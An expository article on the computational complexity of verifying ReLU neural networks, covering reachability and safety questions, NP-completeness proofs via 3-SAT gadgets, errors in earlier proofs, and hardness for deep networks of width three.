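# The computational complexity of verifying neural networks

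## What is asked of a network, and how hardness is measured

Neural network verification is the problem of deciding whether a neural network produces an acceptable output for every input in a given set. Testing runs the network on a finite sample, so it can find faults but cannot rule them out. Verification has to cover the whole set, which is usually infinite, such as all images that differ from a particular photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Engineers want such guarantees for networks in cars, medical devices and power grids. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed for verification must grow with the network. Some versions of the problem are no harder than linear programming, many are NP-complete or harder, and a few cannot be solved by any algorithm.

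### Networks and their size

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b for a weight matrix A and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every coordinate of the result. The layers before the last are hidden layers, and their units are neurons. Throughout, d is the number of inputs, k is the number of hidden layers, and n is the width, the number of neurons per hidden layer. In papers that also count the output layer, the number of layers is ℓ = k + 1.

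The most important activation function here is ReLU, which maps t to max(0, t). A ReLU is on when its argument is positive, and outputs that argument; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Small ReLU networks can compute familiar functions exactly. For example, *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three ReLUs that computes the maximum of two numbers x₁ and x₂: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger.

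Weights and biases are rational numbers, since an algorithm needs a finite input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of writing each weight as a pair of binary integers, numerator and denominator, and defining the encoding size of the network as the total number of bits. The encoding size N of a verification problem also counts the bits of the specification. The integer 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 bits in binary, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the value of the weights rather than their length in bits can take time exponential in N.

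### Reachability questions and safety questions

A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, all of which must hold. The box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 is an example. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, define the reachability question as whether some input meets a linear input specification and produces an output that meets a linear output specification. In practice, the output specification usually describes bad outputs, so a yes answer means that a violation exists.

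The safety question asks whether all allowed inputs give allowed outputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) studies it alongside reachability under the name "verification of interval property". The two questions are complementary, but one safety question can require several reachability questions. For example, if the allowed outputs are those that satisfy five inequalities, an output is bad if it breaks any one of them. The safety question then becomes five reachability questions, and the network is safe when the answer to all five is no.

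Local robustness, the property that people verify most, fits this form. Given an image x̄ that a classifier f puts in class c, and a tolerance ε, the nearby images are those with −ε ≤ xᵢ − x̄ᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i, which makes 2d linear inequalities. The classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. For each rival class j, the question is whether some nearby x has fⱼ(x) ≥ f_c(x), so ten classes give nine reachability questions (ties count as errors here). Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, stress that robustness certification is exactly this question over a box, so a hardness proof that works only for some odd, scattered set of inputs would not cover the practical problem. The choice of distance also matters, because the condition stays linear when distance is the largest change in any pixel or the sum of all changes, but not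 when it is Euclidean.

Verification tools work on the same questions. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the annual competition for these tools. Each instance consists of a network, a timeout and a specification that defines what counts as a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the specification and refutes it by finding one that does.

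### A network with two ReLUs

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs in the box 0 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 and one hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The activation pattern of an input is which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant 0, so the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The inputs with a given pattern form a polygon, and an affine function on a polygon takes its maximum at a corner. We can therefore find the maximum of y by evaluating it at the corners of each pattern's region. Neighbouring formulas agree on a shared border, so the table includes the border in both regions.

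| h₁ | h₂ | Region of the box | y on the region | Corners | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (⅓, ⅓) | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | (0, 0), (½, 0), (⅓, ⅓) | ½ |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2 − 4x₁ − 2x₂ | (0, 1), (1, 1), (⅓, ⅓) | 0 |
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2 − 3x₁ − 3x₂ | (½, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (⅓, ⅓) | ½ |

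The maximum of y is ½, at (½, 0), in the middle of an edge. Someone who checked only the four corners of the box would get the values 0, −1, 0 and −4 and might conclude that y never exceeds 0.

The safety property y ≤ 0.4 does not hold everywhere in the box, as the single point (½, 0) proves. The weaker property y ≤ 0.6 does hold everywhere, but proving it required checking all four rows of the table.

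With m ReLUs there can be 2ᵐ rows, more than a billion for m = 30, but often most of them are empty. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) used the same corner argument to maximise networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs exactly. Every candidate corner lies where three planes meet, and each plane is either a face of the box or a boundary where a ReLU switches. That left 8,436 triples of planes to try instead of 2³² patterns. The saving shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows.

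### Measuring hardness

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that an algorithm must answer for every instance in a given set. Here, an instance is a network with its two specifications. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times some fixed power of N. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for B then gives one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Many hardness proofs for network verification reduce from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a Boolean formula whose clauses have three literals each. The reduction turns the formula into a network that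 can reach a target output exactly when such an assignment exists.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Reachability is in P when every activation is the identity, because the network is then a single affine map and reachability can be solved as a linear program.

NP consists of the problems in which every yes-instance has a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For ReLU reachability, an activation pattern can serve as the certificate, because checking it only requires solving a linear program. Sälzer and Lange proved that this problem is NP-complete. In coNP, the no-instances have short certificates. The safety question for ReLU networks is in coNP because a single violation proves that the answer is no.

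PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that a reachability problem is PSPACE-complete. In this problem, the network runs in fixed-point arithmetic, the problem instance states the number of bits, and the specifications can constrain single bits.

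For the top of the scale, feed the output of a network back in as its next input, over and over, and ask whether the state ever enters a target region. Bournez and colleagues show that for ReLU networks only four neurons wide the answer depends on how the instance limits the number of rounds. If the limit is in binary, twenty digits can allow a million rounds, and the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the analogue of NP with certificates and checking time of exponential length. With no limit at all the problem is undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. (Write the limit in unary, as a row of that many strokes, and the problem drops back to NP-complete.)

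P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME. Theorists have proved that NP and NEXPTIME differ, so a NEXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which was still publicly open in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. He calls this problem a long-standing "warmup" to P ≠ NP, which the proofs do not settle. A few days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of unpublished results but still described P versus NP as something AI might solve.

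### Which side of NP a question falls on

Reachability questions fall on the NP side and safety questions on the coNP side. Papers call both "verification", which makes the difference easy to miss. *Fractal Gadgets*, by Bournez and colleagues, distinguishes them, proving that for narrow ReLU networks the existential question is NP-complete and the universal one is coNP-complete.

The distinction doesn't affect running time, since an algorithm for one question solves the other by flipping its answer, but it does affect how easily an answer can be proved. Someone who finds a violation can provide the input that causes it, and anyone can check it by running the network. Someone who reports that a network is safe may have no proof that is as easy to check. Unless NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt, no proof system has a polynomial-length, quickly checkable proof for every safe network. In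 the competition's rules, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation when two tools disagree, because that tool can prove its claim with a single input.

### What a worst-case result means

NP-completeness is a worst-case property of a problem. If P ≠ NP, every exact verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks and specifications. We cannot infer from this how common those instances are, or whether a particular network used in practice is one of them.

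Hardness in this sense describes how running time grows as networks get larger, so the classification is uninformative for a single network. Suppose the network has 1,000 ReLUs. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ activation patterns, which is a constant, so solving one linear program per pattern checks any linear specification of this network in time polynomial in the length of the specification. The algorithm counts as polynomial even though it would take far too long to run.

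A theorem by Soltanalian gives evidence that hard instances don't require weights aligned so exactly that any real training process would miss them. In the theorem, an adversary picks a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, then shifts every weight and bias independently. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, randomised algorithms with a small chance of error could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes.

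The proof starts from formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The corresponding network's maximum output is at least m/60 above the safety threshold in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it stays smaller than the margin and flips the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

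So the hard instances are not isolated points. But an adversary still chose them, and training does not select networks for being hard to verify. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and that fast algorithms may still be possible when training produces large margins or when few ReLUs can switch within the input region. Exact tools deal with the worst case by leaving some instances unsolved. In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero.

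### Four choices that fix the complexity

The complexity of a verification problem depends on the activation function, the shape of the network, the arithmetic and the property.

Reachability is in P for networks with identity activations and NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations. For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), no decision procedure is known, and Wurm's 2024 paper traces the difficulty to an open problem of Tarski's about the exponential function. Reachability for ReLU networks can be decided in polynomial time if they are one neuron wide, but it is already NP-complete at width 4, even with a single input.

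The choices also interact. Alsmann and colleagues find that the problem is NP-complete with bit-level specifications if the weights are already in the machine's number format, and with linear specifications even if the bit-width is part of the instance. It becomes PSPACE-hard only when the specifications are bit-level and the bit-width is part of the instance.

The properties discussed so far concern inputs to a network whose weights are known. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) also lets the weights vary, as they would after a memory fault, and asks whether some combination of input and faulty weights leads to a bad output. This problem is complete for ∃ℝ, even when every activation is the identity. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to solving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, and it lies between NP and PSPACE.

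## Why checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer

Proving that ReLU reachability is NP-complete means proving both that it is in NP and that it is NP-hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed the result in an appendix to *Reluplex*, a paper on a verification algorithm that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs, but both halves of their proof have gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021) closed the gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, then looked for the simplest networks that are still hard to verify.

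### An activation pattern as the certificate

An activation pattern takes one bit per ReLU, so it is never longer than the description of the network. To check a guessed pattern, write a linear program with one variable for each input, neuron and output. A ReLU with argument s and output h contributes two constraints, which depend on its bit:

- on: s ≥ 0 and h = s
- off: s ≤ 0 and h = 0

The outputs are affine functions of the last hidden layer, so they add only linear equations. The two specifications are already linear inequalities. The resulting linear program is about as large as the instance and is solvable in polynomial time.

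Take the network from the previous section, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂ on the unit square, and ask whether y can reach 0.4. If the guess is that h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the program consists of the box constraints and

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ = x₁ − x₂

2x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, h₂ = 0

y = h₁ − 2h₂, y ≥ 0.4

The point (½, 0) solves this program, with y = ½. The opposite guess, h₁ off and h₂ on, forces y = −2h₂ ≤ 0, so its program has no solution. A failed guess doesn't rule out a solution under another pattern, so this method certifies only yes answers.

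The check is correct because the constraints force h = ReLU(s) at every neuron, so any solution of the program is a run of the network that meets both specifications. Conversely, if some run meets both specifications, its values solve the program for the pattern of ReLUs that are on in that run. A ReLU with s = 0 fits either bit, and both give h = 0.

In their 2022 article, Sälzer and Lange extend the same argument to every piecewise linear activation function by guessing which piece each neuron uses. They also allow "or" in the specifications, since the certificate can record which alternative holds. Bollig proves NP-completeness for a still larger family of problems, where one formula can involve several networks, as long as the problem is only to decide whether suitable numbers exist.

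A mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can express the same guess. For each ReLU, introduce a variable z that is 0 or 1, and require

h − r = s, h ≥ 0, r ≥ 0, h ≤ M(1 − z), r ≤ Mz

Setting z = 0 forces r to be 0 and the ReLU to be on, while z = 1 forces h to be 0 and the ReLU to be off. The constant M must be at least as large as |s| for every allowed input. Sälzer and Lange point out that such a constant is guaranteed to exist only when the input specification bounds every input. The activation-pattern proof doesn't need this constant.

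### Why a guessed input needs a length bound

Katz and colleagues used a more obvious certificate, the input itself. They guess an input, run the network on it and check the output, which takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the length of the input. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof contains no argument that every yes-instance has a satisfying input with few enough digits to write down.

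This objection matters because some simple systems of equations have only very long solutions. If x₁ = 2 and each later number is the square of the one before, the number after t squarings is 2 to the power 2ᵗ. It has more than 2ᵗ binary digits, although the system has only t + 1 short equations. Other equations, such as x² = 2, have no rational solution at all.

Neither can happen with ReLU networks. Fixing the activation pattern of an input that works gives a linear program with rational coefficients and at least one solution. By a standard theorem, this program has a solution of polynomial length. This is because some solution can be found by solving a subset of the constraints as equations, and by Cramer's rule each of its coordinates is a ratio of two determinants. An r × r determinant whose entries are integers of size at most B is no larger than (rB)ʳ, so it has at most about r log₂(rB)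 bits.

Sälzer and Lange state this bound as a corollary in the 2022 article. The certificate of Katz and colleagues therefore does work, but the proof uses the activation pattern. The bound also means that any network that violates a linear specification has a counterexample short enough to write down exactly.

### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof reduces from 3-SAT, using a formula with v variables and m clauses. The network gets one input xᵢ for each Boolean variable Xᵢ, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The rest of the network consists of gadgets, small groups of neurons that each represent one part of the formula. Alsmann and colleagues give versions of the literal, clause and conjunction gadgets in which every node is a ReLU.

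| Part of the formula | Gadget | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Xᵢ | ReLU(xᵢ) | 1 if Xᵢ is true, 0 if false |
| Literal ¬Xᵢ | ReLU(1 − xᵢ) | 0 if Xᵢ is true, 1 if false |
| Clause whose three literal values add up to s | ReLU(ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)) | 0 if s = 0, 1 if s ≥ 1 |
| Conjunction of clauses whose values add up to c | ReLU(c − (m − 1)) | 1 if all m clauses are 1, otherwise 0 |
| "xᵢ is 0 or 1" | ReLU(½ − ReLU(½ − xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − ½)) | 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, positive if xᵢ is in between |

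The last gadget is needed because the inputs are real numbers. No linear specification can restrict an input to 0 and 1, because a set defined by linear inequalities contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The gadget's two inner ReLUs add up to the distance between xᵢ and ½, so for xᵢ between 0 and 1 the gadget outputs the distance from xᵢ to the nearer endpoint. It also outputs 0 outside this interval, so the input specification must include 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. The output specification requires the conjunction gadget to output 1 and each of the v gadgets of the last kind to output 0.

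Consider the formula

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃)

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Literal sums s | Clause values | Conjunction | "0 or 1" gadgets | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1½, 1½, 1½ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | ½, ½, ½ | no |

The first input corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The second makes the middle clause false. The third passes every clause but doesn't correspond to any assignment, and only the "0 or 1" gadgets exclude it.

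In general, a satisfying assignment gives an input of zeros and ones that meets the specification. Conversely, any input that meets the specification consists of zeros and ones, so we can read a satisfying assignment off it. The gadgets fit into four layers of ReLUs. Values computed early pass through later ReLUs unchanged because they are never negative. The whole network has at most 7v + 3m + 1 ReLUs, or 31 in the example, so a program can construct it in polynomial time.

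Alsmann and colleagues reuse the reduction for quantised networks. It still works in computer arithmetic because 0, ½ and 1 can be represented exactly.

### The gadget that let everything through

Katz and colleagues used the same strategy with a different gadget for the inputs. For a very small number ε, it computes

g(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

Their specification requires 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ ε, which they claimed would force x to lie within ε of either 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange noticed that x = 2ε gives g(x) = 0, which the specification permits. The condition doesn't exclude any x from 0 to 1, because g(x) lies between 0 and ε for all of them.

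This breaks the reduction, because every formula now maps to a yes-instance. If every input is ½, each literal has the value ½ and the literals in each clause sum to 1½, so every clause passes. For example, three variables and all combinations of negations give eight different clauses. Every assignment makes one of them false, so no assignment satisfies all eight, but the point (½, ½, ½) still meets the specification.

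Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty gadget with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired their reduction in a 2021 extended version of their paper, keeping g but requiring its value to be at least ε/2, which forces x to be close to 0 or 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, the extended version still lacks the bound on the length of a guessed input.

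Another attempted proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska in 2018, had a related problem. It used the sign function to turn real numbers into truth values. Sälzer and Lange objected that adding the same number to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 gives −1 and 1. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the theorem, and the repairs changed only its proof.

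### One hidden layer and one output

The network for the example formula has four layers and four outputs. Sälzer and Lange showed that neither the depth nor the extra outputs are necessary. Write sⱼ for the sum of the literal values in clause j, where a negated literal ¬Xᵢ counts as 1 − xᵢ. Their network computes

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

The input specification is again 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, and the output specification is y = v/2. Since sⱼ is an affine function of the inputs, negation only changes the weights and bias of the clause's ReLU and needs no extra neurons.

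This works because y is at most v/2, and it equals v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal. Each bracket is the distance from xᵢ to ½, which is at most ½ and equals ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. Each clause term subtracts a positive amount unless sⱼ ≥ 1. A sum can reach its upper limit only if every term does, so the conjunction gadget is no longer needed.

On the three inputs in the table above, y is 3/2, 1/2 and 0, so only the first reaches the target of 3/2. The network has 2v + m ReLUs, which is nine for this formula instead of 31.

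An unsatisfiable formula shows the other case. With one variable and repeated literals, the formula (X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X) requires X to be both true and false. It gives

y = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(1 − 3x) − ReLU(3x − 2)

The maximum of y on the interval is 1/6, at x = ⅓ and x = ⅔, well short of the target ½. Because the target is also the upper limit, y ≥ v/2 would do equally well as a specification. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether the maximum of a network with a single hidden layer reaches a given threshold. (Formulas in which many clauses must fail lead to hardness of approximation as well.)

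Simplifying the connections instead of the layers does not help either. In one variant by Sälzer and Lange, each ReLU has at most one input with a non-zero weight. The only ReLUs are those that check for 0 or 1, while each clause simply outputs sⱼ and the output specification requires sⱼ ≥ 1. This costs v + m outputs. If every node has to be a ReLU, two non-zero inputs per node are enough. For literal values a, b and c, the 2022 article by Sälzer and Lange uses the deeper clause gadget

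ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a − b) − c))

The 2021 paper left open whether the problem remains hard with both restrictions, one hidden layer and at most two non-zero inputs per ReLU. A short reduction from Max-2-SAT shows that it does. In Max-2-SAT, which is NP-complete, each clause has two literals on different variables, and the question is whether some assignment leaves at most q clauses false. The reduction uses the earlier formula for y, but multiplies each bracket by m + 1. Moving xᵢ away from ½ then raises its bracket faster than the m clause terms can lower y, so the maximum occurs where all inputs are 0 or 1. At such inputs, y equals (m + 1)v/2 minus the number of false clauses, so y can reach (m + 1)v/2 − q exactly when the Max-2-SAT answer is yes.

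### Three parameter values are enough

The hardness does not depend on the particular weights and biases in the gadgets. The basic reduction by Sälzer and Lange uses only −1, 0, ½ and 1, but they also proved that for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d.

With these parameters the numbers 0 and 1 are no longer convenient truth values, so the construction uses the two values that the parameters single out. The expression

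d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

is zero at exactly two points, x = 1/c and x = −d/c². The first stands for true and the second for false. If c = 2 and d = 3, true is ½ and false is −¾. Substituting ½ gives 3 − 0 − 2 · 3/2 = 0, and substituting −¾ gives 3 − 2 · 3/2 − 0 = 0.

Negation now requires a second input x̄ᵢ for each variable. The network outputs a multiple of xᵢ + x̄ᵢ, and the specification sets this output to 0, so x̄ᵢ must equal −xᵢ. Small gadgets use these two inputs to give every true literal the value −dc and every false literal 0. Other constants come from chains of identity nodes with weight −c, where a bias of d becomes dc² after two steps and dc⁴ after four.

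If c is at least 1, a clause whose literal values add up to s outputs

dc⁴ − c·ReLU(dc² + c²s)

In the example with c = 2 and d = 3, this is 48 − 2·ReLU(12 + 4s). A clause with no true literal has s = 0 and outputs 24. One true literal makes s = −6, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause outputs 48, as it does with more true literals. The last node sums the clause outputs with weight d = 3, and the specification requires the total to be 144m, which is possible only if every clause outputs 48. For c below 1, Sälzer and Lange replace dc² inside the ReLU with dc⁴.

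Restricting the parameters makes the network deeper and larger. It has six hidden layers, 2v inputs, 2v + 1 outputs and many identity nodes. In an ordinary ReLU network, two ReLUs can replace an identity node, because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Sälzer and Lange used this in 2022 to prove that reachability is NP-hard when every hidden node is a ReLU, a case their earlier paper had left open. But the replacement requires the negative of each weight, so the parameters stay within the permitted set only when c = d. Otherwise, it adds c and −d to that set.

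When c = d, the proof works even without the value 0. To replace the 0 weights that normally leave two neurons unconnected, Sälzer and Lange give each hidden neuron a copy and connect the pair to the next neuron with weights c and −c, so that their contributions cancel. Where the original network had a connection, both copies get the same weight and the signal doubles. Over the whole network this multiplies the output by 2⁷, so the specification has to change to match. Fourteen extra inputs cancel the biases that should have been 0. This version also needs input specifications that link different inputs, such as xᵢ = −x̄ᵢ, while bounds on single inputs are enough when 0 is available.

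The theorems show that restricting the weights to a few values, or the network to one hidden layer, cannot by itself guarantee fast verification. Sälzer and Lange go further. They remark that practical networks easily meet the theorems' requirements, and conclude that useful classes of networks with fast exact verification are unlikely to exist. This doesn't follow, because almost every trained network contains a negative parameter and a positive one, whether or not its weights encode a difficult formula. The theorems also don't cover networks with a fixed number of inputs or a fixed width, because all of these constructions use at least one input per Boolean variable and a width that grows with the formula. Bournez and colleagues avoid both by storing a whole assignment in the digits of a single input, but their network is much deeper.

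## Deep networks only a few neurons wide

In *Fractal Gadgets*, Bournez and colleagues fix the width at a small constant and let only the depth grow, to find the width at which verification becomes hard. Such a network can hold only a few numbers at a time, so it works like a program that has only a few variables and runs one step per layer.

### One neuron per layer

A hidden layer with one neuron maps a number h to ReLU(ah + b). This function never decreases if a is positive and never increases if a is negative. Compositions of monotone functions are monotone, so a network of width 1 can't both rise and fall over its input range. Monotonicity also keeps the number of linear pieces small, because a ReLU adds breakpoints only where its argument reaches or leaves zero, and a monotone argument does this at most twice. Bournez and colleagues bound the number of pieces after L hidden layers by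 2L + 2. An algorithm can therefore list all the pieces in polynomial time, find the single interval of inputs with output 0, and compare it with the allowed inputs.

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that networks with d inputs and a continuous monotone activation need width at least d + 1 to approximate every continuous function on a bounded region. With one input, they need width at least 2, because a width-1 network can compute only monotone functions.

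Two neurons per layer can produce a number of linear pieces exponential in the depth. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it k times takes k hidden layers and gives a zigzag with 2ᵏ pieces.

But a large number of pieces doesn't by itself make verification hard. The zigzag network passes a single number from one layer to the next, and a continuous function maps an interval to an interval. We can therefore compute the endpoints of the interval of reachable values one layer at a time, without examining the 2ᵏ pieces. This method fails when the layers pass two numbers, because the reachable points then form a region in the plane that can be far more complicated than an interval. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proved that reachability within a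 limited number of steps is NP-complete for continuous piecewise linear maps of the unit square. Translating these maps into ReLU networks shows that verification is hard at some fixed width, but doesn't give a useful value for that width.

### A whole assignment in one number

The reduction in *Fractal Gadgets* again starts from 3-SAT, with n variables and m clauses (n is not the width here). It stores a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

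Ordinary binary digits would not work. A function that reads the first binary digit has to jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can use the gap to climb from one value to the other:

lead(x) = 1 for x ≤ ½, 8x − 3 for ½ ≤ x ≤ ¾, and 3 for x ≥ ¾

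The expression 4x − lead(x) then deletes the first digit. It takes 29/64, which is 0.131 in base 4, to 13/16, which is 0.31. The network uses the digits again for the next clause, so it adds lead(x)/4ⁿ, which puts the deleted digit back at the end. Together, the two steps turn 0.131 into 0.311, and after n such rotations x has its original value.

A second number p, initially 0, records which clauses are false. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p by ¾ + p/4, which puts a 3 in front of the digits already there. It then rotates x through all its digits. The first true literal of the clause subtracts ¾ from p and so turns the new 3 into a 0. Further true literals change nothing, because the subtraction applies only while p is at least ¾. Here is the run for 29/64 and the three-clause formula from the previous section:

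| Clause | True? | p at the start of the clause | p at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ | yes | 3/4 | 0 |
| ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃ | no | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃ | yes | 15/16 | 3/16 |

The final value 3/16 is 0.030 in base 4. Its digits list the clauses from last to first, and the 3 marks the middle clause as false. An assignment satisfies the formula exactly when p ends at 0.

The subtraction depends on both p and the truth value e of a literal. To save neurons, the network packs them into the single number e/2 + p/16 and applies a piecewise linear function to it. All the one-variable functions in the construction are nested minima and maxima of affine functions. Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), two neurons can evaluate them level by level, one holding the input and the other the intermediate result. A third neuron stores everything else the network needs later. Reachability is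 therefore NP-complete at width 3 if the inputs are restricted to the 2ⁿ valid codes.

Every assignment has exactly one code, so other hardness results for 3-SAT also transfer to width-3 networks with inputs restricted to valid codes. Another gadget counts the 3s in p and outputs the number of false clauses. Bournez and colleagues use it to prove that counting the codes with output 0 is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many certificates an NP problem has. Deciding whether more than half of the codes have output 0 is complete for PP, the corresponding class for majority questions. Approximating the smallest output is also hard, since for every constant η > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of 0 from a minimum of at least (⅛ − η)m. This follows from Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT formulas in which an eighth of the clauses must fail.

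### Inputs that are not codes

A verifier has to consider every x between 0 and 1, and almost none of these is a code. On the others, the clause layers could output 0 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Earlier layers cannot fix this by mapping every input to a code, because a continuous function from an interval to a finite set is constant. Bazille and colleagues faced the same problem with their maps, and had to control the path of every point that encodes nothing.

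*Fractal Gadgets* instead makes the network detect inputs that aren't valid codes. Suppose F deletes the first digit of x if it is 1 or 3, and otherwise outputs 1. Since F(1) = 1, a value that reaches 1 stays there. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly when x is a valid code with n digits. For example, repeatedly applying F takes 29/64 to 13/16, then 1/4, then 0, while 5/8 goes straight to 1.

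This F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and at ¾, so a ReLU network can't compute it. Replacing each jump with a steep line over the interval of length ε just to its left gives a continuous function F_ε that needs only two neurons per layer. Stacking n copies of the network for F_ε applies the function n times, which lets a network of polynomial size single out 2ⁿ points.

The stacked network still outputs 0 at every valid code, but the steep lines create extra zeros. For example, when n = 2 and x = ¼ − ε/4, the first application gives ¼ and the second gives 0, although x is not a code. Bournez and colleagues prove that every extra zero lies within ε of a code with fewer than n digits. Here the shorter code is ¼, or 0.1 in base 4.

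A filter makes these zeros harmless. It uses the function lead to read n digits of x and writes them into a new number, treating a missing digit as 1. An input just below ¼ therefore becomes 0.11, which encodes the assignment (true, true). If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment makes some clause false, as every assignment does.

Near some of the shorter codes, the filter's output is slightly wrong, and the later layers magnify the error. Each rotation can multiply an error in x by 4, and there are mn rotations. The proof bounds the magnification by 2n in the filter, 16ᵐⁿ in the clause layers and 4 to the power m² + 1 in the counter. For three variables and three clauses, the product of these bounds is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

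To compensate, the construction sets ε = 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)), which is 2⁻⁷⁶ in this example. This keeps the error in the count of false clauses to at most 1/16 near a shorter code. Although ε is exponentially small, it has only polynomially many binary digits, so the network's encoding size stays polynomial.

The network's final output is the count of false clauses plus the value of the stacked F_ε. If an assignment satisfies the formula, its code gives output 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is at least ½ for every x from 0 to 1, because one of the following holds:

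- The stacked F_ε is already at least ½.
- The first n digits of x are all 1 or 3. The filter cuts off the rest and produces an exact code, for which at least one clause is false.
- x lies within ε of a shorter code, so the count is at least 15/16.

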